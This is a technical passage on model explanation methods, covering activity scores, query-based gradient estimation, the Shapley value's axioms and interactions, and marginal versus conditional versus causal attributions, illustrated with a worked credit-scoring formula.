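Constantine and Diaz propose ranking the original features by activity scores. To compute a feature's score, the analyst squares the feature's entry in each direction kept, multiplies the square by that direction's eigenvalue, and adds up the results. In the loan example, income and debt each score 4, and missed payments score 1. Squaring removes the signs, so the analyst has to look at the direction itself to see that debt lowers the model's output.

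In a test on a formula with seven inputs for the cycle time of a piston, the piston's surface area ranked first and the initial volume of gas second by both activity score and total Sobol index. The piston's weight ranked third by activity score, while the stiffness of its spring ranked third by Sobol index. The two measures can differ much more in other models, because steep slopes need not produce much variance. For example, if f = x + 0.1 sin(100y), where x and y are independent and have variance 1, the average squared slope is about 50 for y and 1 for x, but y contributes only 0.5% of the variance in the output. Whether such small, rapid changes in the output matter depends on the purpose, and they might matter a great deal to someone who wants to know why two nearly identical applicants got different scores.

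### Estimating gradients from queries

The owner of a neural network can usually compute its gradients exactly, but someone with only query access has to estimate them. The simplest way is to raise one feature by a small amount h, run the model again and divide the change in the output by h. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), with h = 0.1, the score moves from −1 to −0.8 when income rises, to −1.2 when debt rises and to −1.1 when missed payments rise. The slopes are therefore 2, −2 and −1.

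Estimating each gradient this way takes d + 1 queries for a model with d features, so averaging over M inputs takes M(d + 1), the same formula as for total Sobol indices. With 100 features and 300 inputs, that is 30,300 queries.

*Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (Constantine, 2015) reduces the number of queries by measuring slopes along k random directions instead of along every feature. Each slope takes one extra query regardless of the number of features, so the total falls to M(k + 1). An algorithm then looks for a small set of directions that fits all the measured slopes. This works because different random directions at different inputs each reveal part of the same structure. In a test with 100 features and 300 gradients, the error fell sharply once k exceeded 50. With k = 60, the method would use 18,300 queries instead of 30,300. But the test calculated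 the slopes from exact gradients, so it didn't include the errors that come from choosing h.

Errors in estimated slopes can be serious for black boxes. If a lender rounds its scores to whole numbers, changing an input by a small step h usually doesn't change the score. Decision trees cause a similar problem without rounding, because their output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Almost every estimated slope is 0 when h is small, and when h is large, the estimates depend heavily on h. Sobol indices are a safer choice for such models because they don't require slopes.

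### When no direction stands out

Some smooth functions have no active subspace either. One is the squared distance from the origin, f(x) = ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d². Its gradient is 2x, so

C = 4E[xxᵀ]

Suppose the distribution of inputs is radially symmetric, or unchanged by any rotation. The features then have equal variances and no correlation, so C is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are all equal, and the model is equally steep on average in every direction. The output still depends on a single number, the distance from the origin, but no single direction captures that distance.

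An analyst who keeps one direction anyway gets an arbitrary answer. In an example from Constantine and Diaz, f = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 with inputs spread evenly over a square, keeping one direction can give the two features activity scores of 1/3 and 0, although they play identical roles. Constantine and Diaz recommend cutting only at a large gap between eigenvalues. Such a gap also makes the directions easier to estimate accurately.

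The same function does have preferred directions if the inputs are the bank's applicants. E[xxᵀ] is then the covariance matrix S, so C = 4S. The eigenvectors of C are therefore the principal components of the applicants' features, and its eigenvalues are 7.2, 4 and 0.8. These directions come entirely from the correlation between income and debt, since the function depends on all three features in the same way.

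## The Shapley value of a feature

Principal components and active subspaces combine the features and describe many inputs at once, whereas the Shapley value keeps the original features and explains one output at a time.

### Coalitions and orderings

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule v that gives the amount each group of players can earn on its own. When the game is a prediction, the players are the model's d features. A coalition S is a subset of features treated as present, with the rest absent, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output for that coalition. Here, every absent feature takes its average value, 0. The choice of how to define absence has large consequences, and the next section discusses it.

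Suppose the bank now adds to its formula a penalty for combining heavy debt with missed payments:

f = 2x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ − 3x₂x₃

The applicant at (1, 1, 1) drops from −1 to −4. Her three features form eight coalitions, each of which takes one model query.

| Features present | Input | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Income | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Debt | (0, 1, 0) | −2 |
| Missed payments | (0, 0, 1) | −1 |
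| Income and debt | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Income and missed payments | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Debt and missed payments | (0, 1, 1) | −6 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | −4 |

Resetting one feature at a time, which worked for the original formula, now gives 2 for income, −5 for debt and −4 for missed payments. These add up to −7 instead of −4, because the rule counts the new penalty of 3 twice.

The Shapley value avoids this by adding the features one after another, so that each ordering counts the penalty once. The change in v when a feature joins a coalition is its marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Three features have six orderings:

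| Order of joining | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | −3.5 | −2.5 |

Every row adds up to −4. Income contributes 2 wherever it joins, while the penalty falls on whichever of the other two features comes later. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. As a formula,

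φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all d! orderings and Pᵢ is the set of features that come before i.

Many orderings repeat the same comparison. Debt joins after both other features in two of the six, and it doesn't matter which of those two came first. Grouping the repeats gives a sum over coalitions that don't contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

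Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the probability that the features before i in a random ordering are exactly the members of S. Those members can appear in |S|! orders, and the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. For debt, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for income alone, 1/6 for missed payments alone and 1/3 for the two together, so its Shapley value is −2/3 − 2/6 − 5/6 − 5/3 = −3.5.

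With d features, each coalition size has the same total weight, 1/d, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. With 10 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, and each of the 126 coalitions of four other features has a weight of 1/1,260. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so most software uses a sample of them.

### Four axioms and one answer

Any other set of weights would also produce numbers. The usual argument for Shapley's is that they follow from four requirements, or axioms.

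| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values add up to v(all features) − v(no features) | The attributions account for the whole gap between the output and the reference |
| Symmetry | If i and j make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither, φᵢ = φⱼ | Features that play identical roles get equal credit |
| Null player | If i never changes v, φᵢ = 0 | A feature that makes no difference gets no credit |
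| Additivity | The values for v + w are the values for v plus the values for w | If a model sums the outputs of many decision trees, its attributions are the sums of the trees' attributions |

To see why only one answer satisfies all four, we can write the applicant's value function as a sum of all-or-nothing games. Each game is worth a fixed amount when every member of some group is present, and zero otherwise. Four games are enough here. Income adds 2, debt adds −2, missed payments add −1, and debt and missed payments together add a further −3.

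In the game with value −3, income changes nothing, so it gets 0 by the null player axiom. Debt and missed payments have identical roles, so they get −1.5 each by symmetry and efficiency. In each of the other three games, a single feature gets the full value. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its values across the games, so debt gets −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 and missed payments get −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. Sarpong and Commey note that every value function has a unique breakdown of this kind, so the same steps work for any model.

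Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the answer for a game even when they apply only to that game, the smaller games its players can form, and sums and differences of these. So it matters little that the axioms are stated for every possible game while the bank has only one model.

### Should an explanation satisfy them?

The null player axiom is the easiest to accept, though whether an unused feature counts as null can depend on the value function. The axiom requires a value of 0 for any feature that never matters, but other features may also get 0, even if they matter a great deal.

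Symmetry rules out using knowledge about cause and effect. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) argue that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and they drop symmetry. They average only over orderings that place causes before their effects. If heavy debt leads people to miss payments, three of the six orderings remain, and the applicant's values become 2, −2 and −4. The whole penalty now falls on missed payments, which someone who blames the debt would not expect. The method makes more sense with value functions that estimate absent features from the present ones, because debt then also gets credit for the missed payments it predicts. The analyst must know some of the causal structure, and the attributions change with that knowledge.

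Additivity has drawn the most criticism. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others. But they also show that without additivity, the other three axioms would allow a rule that gives null features nothing and splits the total equally among the rest. That rule would give the applicant's income −1.33, although income raises her score in every ordering.

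Young's (1982) *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* reaches the same result more naturally. It requires that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is the only one that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry, and additivity follows. The equal split fails the condition, since a change in how the bank treats income would alter the attribution to debt. Young's condition seems a reasonable requirement for an explanation, so the charge of mere convenience is much weaker.

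Kumar and colleagues raise a better objection, about the attributions the axioms produce. Take a model that multiplies independent features with mean 0. Its expected output is 0 unless every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and both features get 0.5. Equal shares are a fair way to credit the features, since both are needed for a nonzero expected output. But they don't show which change would move the output most. Adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by 1.

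Efficiency makes an explanation complete, but it requires dividing up effects that belong to no single feature. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* traces the difficulty to game theory, where players need to divide a payoff, while someone studying a model wants to know how the features affect its output.

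Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When people are asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, they prefer to mention the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues find this fundamentally at odds with dividing the outcome among all three causes. The conflict looks milder once the Shapley values are calculated, because they also strongly favor temperature. If long wings count as 1 and anything else as 0, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

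Dropping efficiency but keeping the other three axioms gives a family of rules called semivalues (*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, 2026). One of them, the Banzhaf value, weights all coalitions equally. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, it gives each feature 1/4, while the Shapley value gives each 1/3. The Banzhaf value therefore leaves a quarter of the output unattributed, which most readers of an explanation would find odder than an equal split.

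### What the equal split hides

The applicant's attributions, 2, −3.5 and −2.5, would be the same if the bank used the formula 2x₁ − 3.5x₂ − 2.5x₃, which has no interaction term. Both formulas give her the same score, but if her missed payments fell to the average, her score would rise by 4 under the real formula and by 2.5 under the other. She cannot tell from the attributions alone which formula the bank uses.

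An interaction can also cancel a feature's own effect. Another applicant has a debt of 1 and missed payments 1.33 standard deviations below average. Debt lowers her score by 2 when it joins before missed payments and raises it by 2 when it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0, even though changing her debt from 0 to 1 with her payment record in place raises her score by 2. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) give a similar example in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero one.

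Real models show the same ambiguity. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains a random forest's prediction for an eight-year-old boy travelling first class on the *Titanic*. His age raises the predicted chance of survival in every sampled ordering, and its Shapley value is 0.25. The contributions of his fare and class change sign with the ordering and average only 0.014 and 0.025. The chapter recommends caution with both, because an important part of their contribution comes from their interaction.

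The remedy is to report interactions separately. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced SHAP interaction values, which compare a feature's effect with and without another feature present. For each coalition S that contains neither i nor j, the comparison is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For debt and missed payments, this is −6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = −3 when S is empty, and it is also −3 when S contains income. The method averages this value over coalitions and assigns half the average to each of the two features. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its shares of these interactions.

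| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Debt | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 |

The main effects on the diagonal now match the formula, and the penalty is visible. But with 100 features, the table has 4,950 pairs to read.

Subtracting a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value can give a misleading main effect when three or more features interact. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 and two interaction values of 1/4, so its main effect comes out as −1/6. It should be 0, because no feature has an effect on its own in this model. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) avoids the problem by giving single features only the effect they have on their own. When interactions are limited to pairs, each of the three pairs in this example gets 1/3.

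Hiabu and colleagues split the model into a sum of functions of one feature, two features and so on. When absent features are filled in without regard to the present ones, a feature's Shapley value equals its own function plus half of each two-feature function that includes it, a third of each three-feature function that includes it, and so on. The analyst can plot the one-feature and two-feature functions, which apply to every applicant. The method is practical only for models whose interactions involve few features at a time, since the number of functions grows exponentially with the number of features that interact.

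### From single predictions to the whole model

A bank may also want to know which features matter across all applicants. The most common summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's Shapley value over many applicants. It ignores the signs because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel.

Main effects and interactions can still cancel inside each Shapley value. For the formula with the penalty, the mean absolute values are 1.60 for income, 1.70 for debt and 1.16 for missed payments. Hiabu and colleagues suggest dropping the signs of the main effects and interactions before adding them up. This gives 1.60, 2.55 and 1.75, so missed payments now rank above income.

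Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, regard the mean absolute Shapley value as a heuristic because it doesn't directly measure how well the model predicts. Their method, SAGE, applies the Shapley formula to the model's performance. Its value function measures how much the features in S reduce the model's average error, compared with always predicting the average. The resulting Shapley values add up to the full model's improvement over that constant prediction. Computing them requires the true outcomes as well as the model's outputs.

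Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output among the features. The value of a coalition S is Var(E[f | x_S]), the part of the output variance that the features in S explain. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) points out that no feature can have a negative effect, because knowing another feature never reduces the explained variance. If the features are independent, each Shapley effect lies between the feature's first-order and total Sobol indices. If they are correlated, the Shapley effects still add up to the total variance, but Sobol indices generally don't.

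The three summaries can give different results even for the bank's original formula, 2x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃. For SAGE, suppose that we measure squared error and that creditworthiness is really 2x₁ − 2x₂ plus noise, so missed payments are useless for predicting it.

| Summary | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, absent features set to 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| SAGE | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
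| Shapley effects | 0.80 (31%) | 0.80 (31%) | 1.00 (38%) |

Missed payments come last by mean absolute SHAP because they have the smallest weight in the formula. They come first by Shapley effects because income and debt largely cancel in the score. SAGE gives them a negative value because using them makes the predictions worse.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets. They retrained models on several thousand subsets of the features and measured the correlation between each model's error and the summed importance of its features. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and the second highest on the other two. Its lead over a simple permutation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the model performs, was never more than 0.003. Removing one feature and retraining did much worse than SAGE, and failed badly on images of handwritten digits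 because neighbouring pixels can replace each other. SAGE also helped find faults. When the experimenters shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing data, its SAGE value fell sharply.

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that global Shapley values are worth using. They argue that most coalitions correspond to models that predict badly, so it is unclear why their behaviour should count. They also ask what a value of 7.2 would mean. They prefer LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the increase in squared error when a feature is unavailable. In its basic form, LOCO is the total Sobol index before division by the variance, and income's would be 1.44. The version they recommend divides this by 0.36, the part of income's variance that the other features can't predict, which gives 4, the square of income's weight in the formula.

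Shapley effects are most disputed when features are correlated. If the bank scored people on income alone, debt would still have a Shapley effect of 32%, because its correlation with income is 0.8. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, treat this as a serious defect. In one of their examples, a feature with a weight of 0.001 gets 20% of the variance because it has a correlation of 0.9 with a feature whose weight is 1. An alternative that weights the orderings unequally reduces its share to less than a millionth. Owen and Prieur accept the sharing, arguing that when two features determine each other exactly, the output is as much a function of one as of the other, so equal credit is reasonable. The 32% is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether debt could stand in for income, but 0 is the right answer for an applicant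 who asks whether the bank looked at her debt.

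## How to treat a feature as absent

A trained model, such as the bank's formula, needs a value for every input, so computing v(S) requires filling in the features outside S. The last section set them to their average, 0. Other rules are just as common, and they can give the same applicant different Shapley values under the same formula. The axioms determine how to divide v among the features, but they don't determine v itself. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this freedom to choose v makes the usual uniqueness claim meaningless.

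### Three value functions

Let x_S be the applicant's own values for the features in S, and let R be the remaining features. A baseline value function fills R from one fixed reference case b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

A marginal value function fills R from the data, whatever the applicant's known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

To estimate it, the analyst takes a sample of real applicants, overwrites the entries in S with hers, runs the model on each altered form and averages the scores. A conditional value function averages only over people who resemble her on S:

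v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Some papers call the last two "interventional" and "observational", or "off-manifold" and "on-manifold". Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree when the features are independent. Otherwise they generally differ.

A baseline lets the explainer choose the comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan may want an explanation limited to things she can change, and that a baseline can provide this by matching her on everything else. If our applicant can't undo her missed payments, the baseline could be (0, 0, 1). Income then gets 2, debt gets −2 and missed payments get 0. But someone has to pick the baseline, and often no choice is clearly best.

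For a linear formula, a baseline of average values gives the same result as the marginal version, but for other models it may not. Suppose a model multiplies income by debt. Its average output is 0.8, because the two are correlated, but its output for a person with average income and debt is 0. For someone whose income and debt are both 1, the baseline version gives each feature 0.5 and the marginal version gives each 0.1.

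The term "SHAP value" can refer to either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula, but their general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, fills in absent features as if they were independent of the present ones. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for the conditional version, explains that this produces marginal values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

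### The loan score under both versions

For the original formula, f = 2x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃, the marginal version gives the applicant at (1, 1, 1) the values 2, −2 and −1. Resetting one feature at a time gives the same values.

In the conditional version, if the bank knows only that her income is 1, it expects a score of 0.4, as in the calculation of the Sobol indices. If it knows only that her debt is 1, it expects an income of 0.8 and a score of −0.4. If it knows both, it expects a score of 0. Income therefore adds 0.4 whether it comes before debt (from 0 to 0.4) or after it (from −0.4 to 0). Debt subtracts 0.4 in either order. Missed payments are independent of the other two, so their contribution stays at −1.

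Now suppose the bank drops debt from the formula, leaving f = 2x₁ − x₃. The applicant's score rises to 1. Her debt no longer affects it, but knowing her debt still helps predict her income. Debt adds 1.6 to the expected score if it comes before income and nothing if it comes after, an average of 0.8. Income adds 2 if it comes before debt and 0.4 if it comes after, an average of 1.2.

| Formula and version | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
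|---|---|---|---|
| Original, marginal | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Original, conditional | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Debt removed, marginal | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Debt removed, conditional | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 |

Another applicant shows the appeal of the conditional version. She has an income of 1, average debt and an average number of missed payments, so the original formula gives her a score of 2. The marginal version assigns 0 to her debt because it is average. The conditional version assigns 0.8 to her debt, because it is low for someone with her income, and the other 1.2 to her income. But the first applicant gets the same two values from the formula without debt, so a reader can't tell from them whether the bank uses debt.

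### Should an unused feature get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A person's real income and debt may influence each other or share a cause, but anyone can change one entry on the form without changing the others. The entries are also the only causes of the model's output. To find the effect of some entries, we therefore set them to the applicant's values and let the others vary as they normally do. The marginal formula gives exactly the resulting average output, and we can use it without knowing how income affects debt in the real world.

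When the bank conditions on a high income, it also revises its estimate of debt, so part of the change in the expected score comes from debt. In the simplest example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first. If both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores the second.

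Under the conditional version, a feature the model doesn't use can still change the value function v, so it can get a nonzero Shapley value. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, which applies to v and not to the model. But someone who hears that irrelevant features get a Shapley value of zero will probably take "irrelevant" to mean unused by the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the conditional version gave nonzero values to the other seven. They warn that a fairness analysis could wrongly conclude that a model depends on a feature it doesn't use. Features the model uses can also get misleading values. Suppose f = 100x + y, and the only cases are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x is 1 increases the output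 by 1, but lowers y's conditional value from 16.1 to −7.9, because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 raises the expected output.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that two models that give the same output for every realistic input should get the same explanation, even if their formulas differ, because both treat each person the same way. Conditional values guarantee this, because they depend only on outputs for realistic inputs. Marginal values can differ between two such models. For example, if other features reveal a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in the formula with a reconstruction from those features. Every decision would stay the same, but the marginal value for sex would fall to 0. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly criticises baseline and marginal methods for overemphasising a model's algebra at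 the expense of its statistical structure.

To demonstrate the problem, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its average marginal value for sex was 0. The conditional values were similar for both networks. Sex may have decided few of the original predictions, so the 98.5% agreement is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it looks.

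This argument has a limit, because debt gets 0.8 in the formula without debt even though nobody tried to reconstruct it. A conditional value for sex can therefore show that a model's outputs are related to sex, but not that the model was designed to use sex or infers it from other features.

### Unrealistic inputs

The marginal version often runs the model on combinations of features that real applicants rarely have. When it holds income at 1 and draws debt from the whole population, about one draw in six has a debt below −1. Among real applicants with an income of 1, only about one in 740 has a debt that low.

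*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) gives an example from mortgage lending. The data contained 28 features calculated from a year of bank transactions, including the lowest and highest balance in a checking account. Drawing one independently of the other produced combinations far outside the data, and can produce an account whose lowest balance is above its highest. For one of the two customers whose explanations are shown, the marginal and conditional Shapley values of a feature had opposite signs.

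Odd inputs do no harm with a linear formula, because each feature has the same effect everywhere. A neural network or a collection of decision trees learns only from its training data, so its output on other kinds of input may be close to arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a third feature that always equals the product of the first two. Varying the third feature while holding the others fixed almost certainly breaks this rule, so the explanation depends on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

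Defenders of the marginal version can reply that odd inputs show how the model responds to each entry. This is convincing for simple formulas, but a complex model's response to an impossible applicant may show nothing about how it treated the real one.

### Estimating what a feature reveals

The conditional version avoids impossible applicants but requires knowing how every group of features depends on every other group, which can seldom be read directly from the data. The obvious estimate is the average score of past applicants who match on the features in S. When incomes and debts are recorded precisely, the only match is often the applicant herself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the first feature added to S then gets the whole difference between her score and the average, whichever feature it is. Averaging over all orderings therefore gives every feature an equal share. For our applicant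 that would be −1/3 each, regardless of how the formula uses each feature.

Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations in the diabetes model and got different attributions, with no clear reason to prefer either.

Aas and colleagues tested four ways to estimate the conditional version. The first assumes that the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, as in the loan example. The second, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution but assumes a Gaussian pattern of dependence between them. The third weights past cases by how similar they are to the person on the features in S. The fourth uses the third method for coalitions of up to three features and one of the first two for larger coalitions, because close matches become scarce as the number of features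 grows.

They used simulated data so that they could calculate the true conditional values. In each of ten batches, they drew 2,000 training cases, fitted a model and explained its predictions for 100 new cases. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but it did worse than every conditional method once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The hardest test had ten features with skewed distributions and many extreme values, and a model made of decision trees:

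| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Similar cases | 0.307 |
| Similar cases, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best method reduced the error by 83%. But Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional value, so a marginal method could not have been the most accurate when the features were dependent.

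Janzing and colleagues ran the opposite test. They generated linear models with three or ten features and defined a feature's true attribution as its weight times its distance from the mean. In 1,000 runs, the marginal version had smaller errors, especially for features with a weight of 0. It also did better on linear models fitted to smartphone motion data. But for a linear model, the true attribution as they defined it is the marginal Shapley value. Each team showed that its preferred method better estimates its preferred quantity, so we can't tell from these tests which quantity to use.

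An experiment by Frye and colleagues is less circular. They generated 10,000 cases. Each had 20 features, all noisy readings of a hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values.

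The marginal version was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. The conditional version made far fewer errors. Mixing features from different cases created new outliers, which distorted the marginal values. This is the best experimental evidence for the conditional version, but the task favours that version because a case is an outlier when its features are inconsistent with each other.

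### An objection to both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a "catch-22". They agree that marginal values depend on unrealistic inputs, but object that conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists.

Suppose the bank's form records both annual and monthly income, and the formula that omits debt uses only the annual figure. Adding monthly income as a feature changes neither the formula nor anyone's score. But the conditional value of debt falls from 0.8 to 0.53, and the two income features get 0.73 each, or 1.47 together instead of 1.2. The marginal values of debt and annual income would stay the same, and monthly income would get 0. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if only one listed a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

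Choosing a better value function doesn't remove every problem. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2 under both the marginal and conditional versions. Her output is already at its maximum, but the positive Shapley value might lead her to conclude that a higher x would raise it further. Kumar and colleagues recommend using Shapley values only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

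### Causal versions

A third group of methods considers changes to the person instead of changes to the form. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means setting the real features in S to the applicant's values and letting the consequences follow. Suppose higher income leads people to borrow more, but debt has no effect on income. Setting income to 1 then raises expected debt to 0.8, while setting debt to 1 leaves expected income at 0. Under the original formula the applicant's values are 1.2, −1.2 and −1. With debt removed they are 2, 0 and −1.

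If debt influenced income instead, perhaps because people borrow to pay for training that raises their income, the formula without debt would give income 1.2 and debt 0.8. If a third factor such as age influenced both, the results would equal the marginal ones. The same data fit all three possibilities, so the analyst has to know which is true.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that setting a feature to its observed value mixes its own influence with what it inherited from its causes. For example, part of the applicant's debt is what we would expect from her income, and only the rest is separate information about her. Their method, DAG-SHAP, uses a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. It fixes the value passed along one arrow at a time and averages each arrow's contribution over the orderings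 that place the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it. It then credits each feature with the contributions of the arrows that leave it.

In the loan example with income driving debt, the arrow from income to the score contributes 2, and the arrow from income to debt contributes −1.6 because her income predicts a debt of 0.8. The arrow from debt to the score contributes −0.4, for the remaining 0.2 of her debt. Income therefore gets 0.4 in total and debt gets −0.4. These match the conditional values for the original formula. When debt is removed from the formula, DAG-SHAP gives income 2 and debt 0, while the conditional values are 1.2 and 0.8.

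Asymmetric Shapley values assigned the whole penalty for combining debt with missed payments to missed payments. But DAG-SHAP adds debt's direct effect after missed payments in one of the three possible orderings of the relevant arrows, so it assigns a third of the penalty to debt.

Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on synthetic data with four features and a neural network. Its mean absolute error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal values, 31.02 for conditional values and 58.75 for causal Shapley values. It also had the smallest error on two real datasets, one of census records and one of wages. But they built their benchmark by giving each feature a separate copy for every arrow in the causal graph, which assumes that attribution should follow individual arrows. The comparison is therefore as circular as those in the earlier simulations. The method also needs a complete causal graph,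 which a bank is unlikely to have.

### Which question each version answers

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that people in different situations need different versions of the Shapley value. They imagine a model that takes two related features and returns the first. In a court, the first feature is whether a convict has reoffended before and the second is race. A convict who asks whether the model is biased should learn that it doesn't use race, so race should get a value of 0. In a hospital, the first feature is a high heart rate, the second is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. Michiels and colleagues think obesity should get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

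The court example supports the marginal version, though a convict might also want to know whether the model's outputs differ by race. The hospital example is a weaker argument for the conditional version because it depends on obesity causing the high heart rate, while conditional values would give the same credit to any feature equally associated with heart rate. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive, but use conditional values because analysts often lack causal knowledge.

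They also propose splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part that works through other features. For the formula without debt, the applicant's debt gets 0 directly and 0.8 through income, and the 0 shows that the formula doesn't use debt. The direct part can still differ from the marginal value. Income's direct part is 1.2, while its marginal value is 2, because in half the orderings her debt has already revealed most of her income.

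Conditional values are the right choice for learning what the features reveal about the output. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that predicted LSD use from whether people had used ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values, which can be computed without retraining it.

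For the formula without debt, the versions answer four different questions about the applicant's debt:

| Question | Version | Value of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula respond to the debt entry? | Marginal | 0 |
| Does debt explain why she scored differently from a particular customer? | Baseline | 0 |
| Does knowing her debt help to predict her score? | Conditional | 0.8 |
| Does her real debt affect her score? | Causal | 0 if income drives debt, 0.8 if debt drives income |

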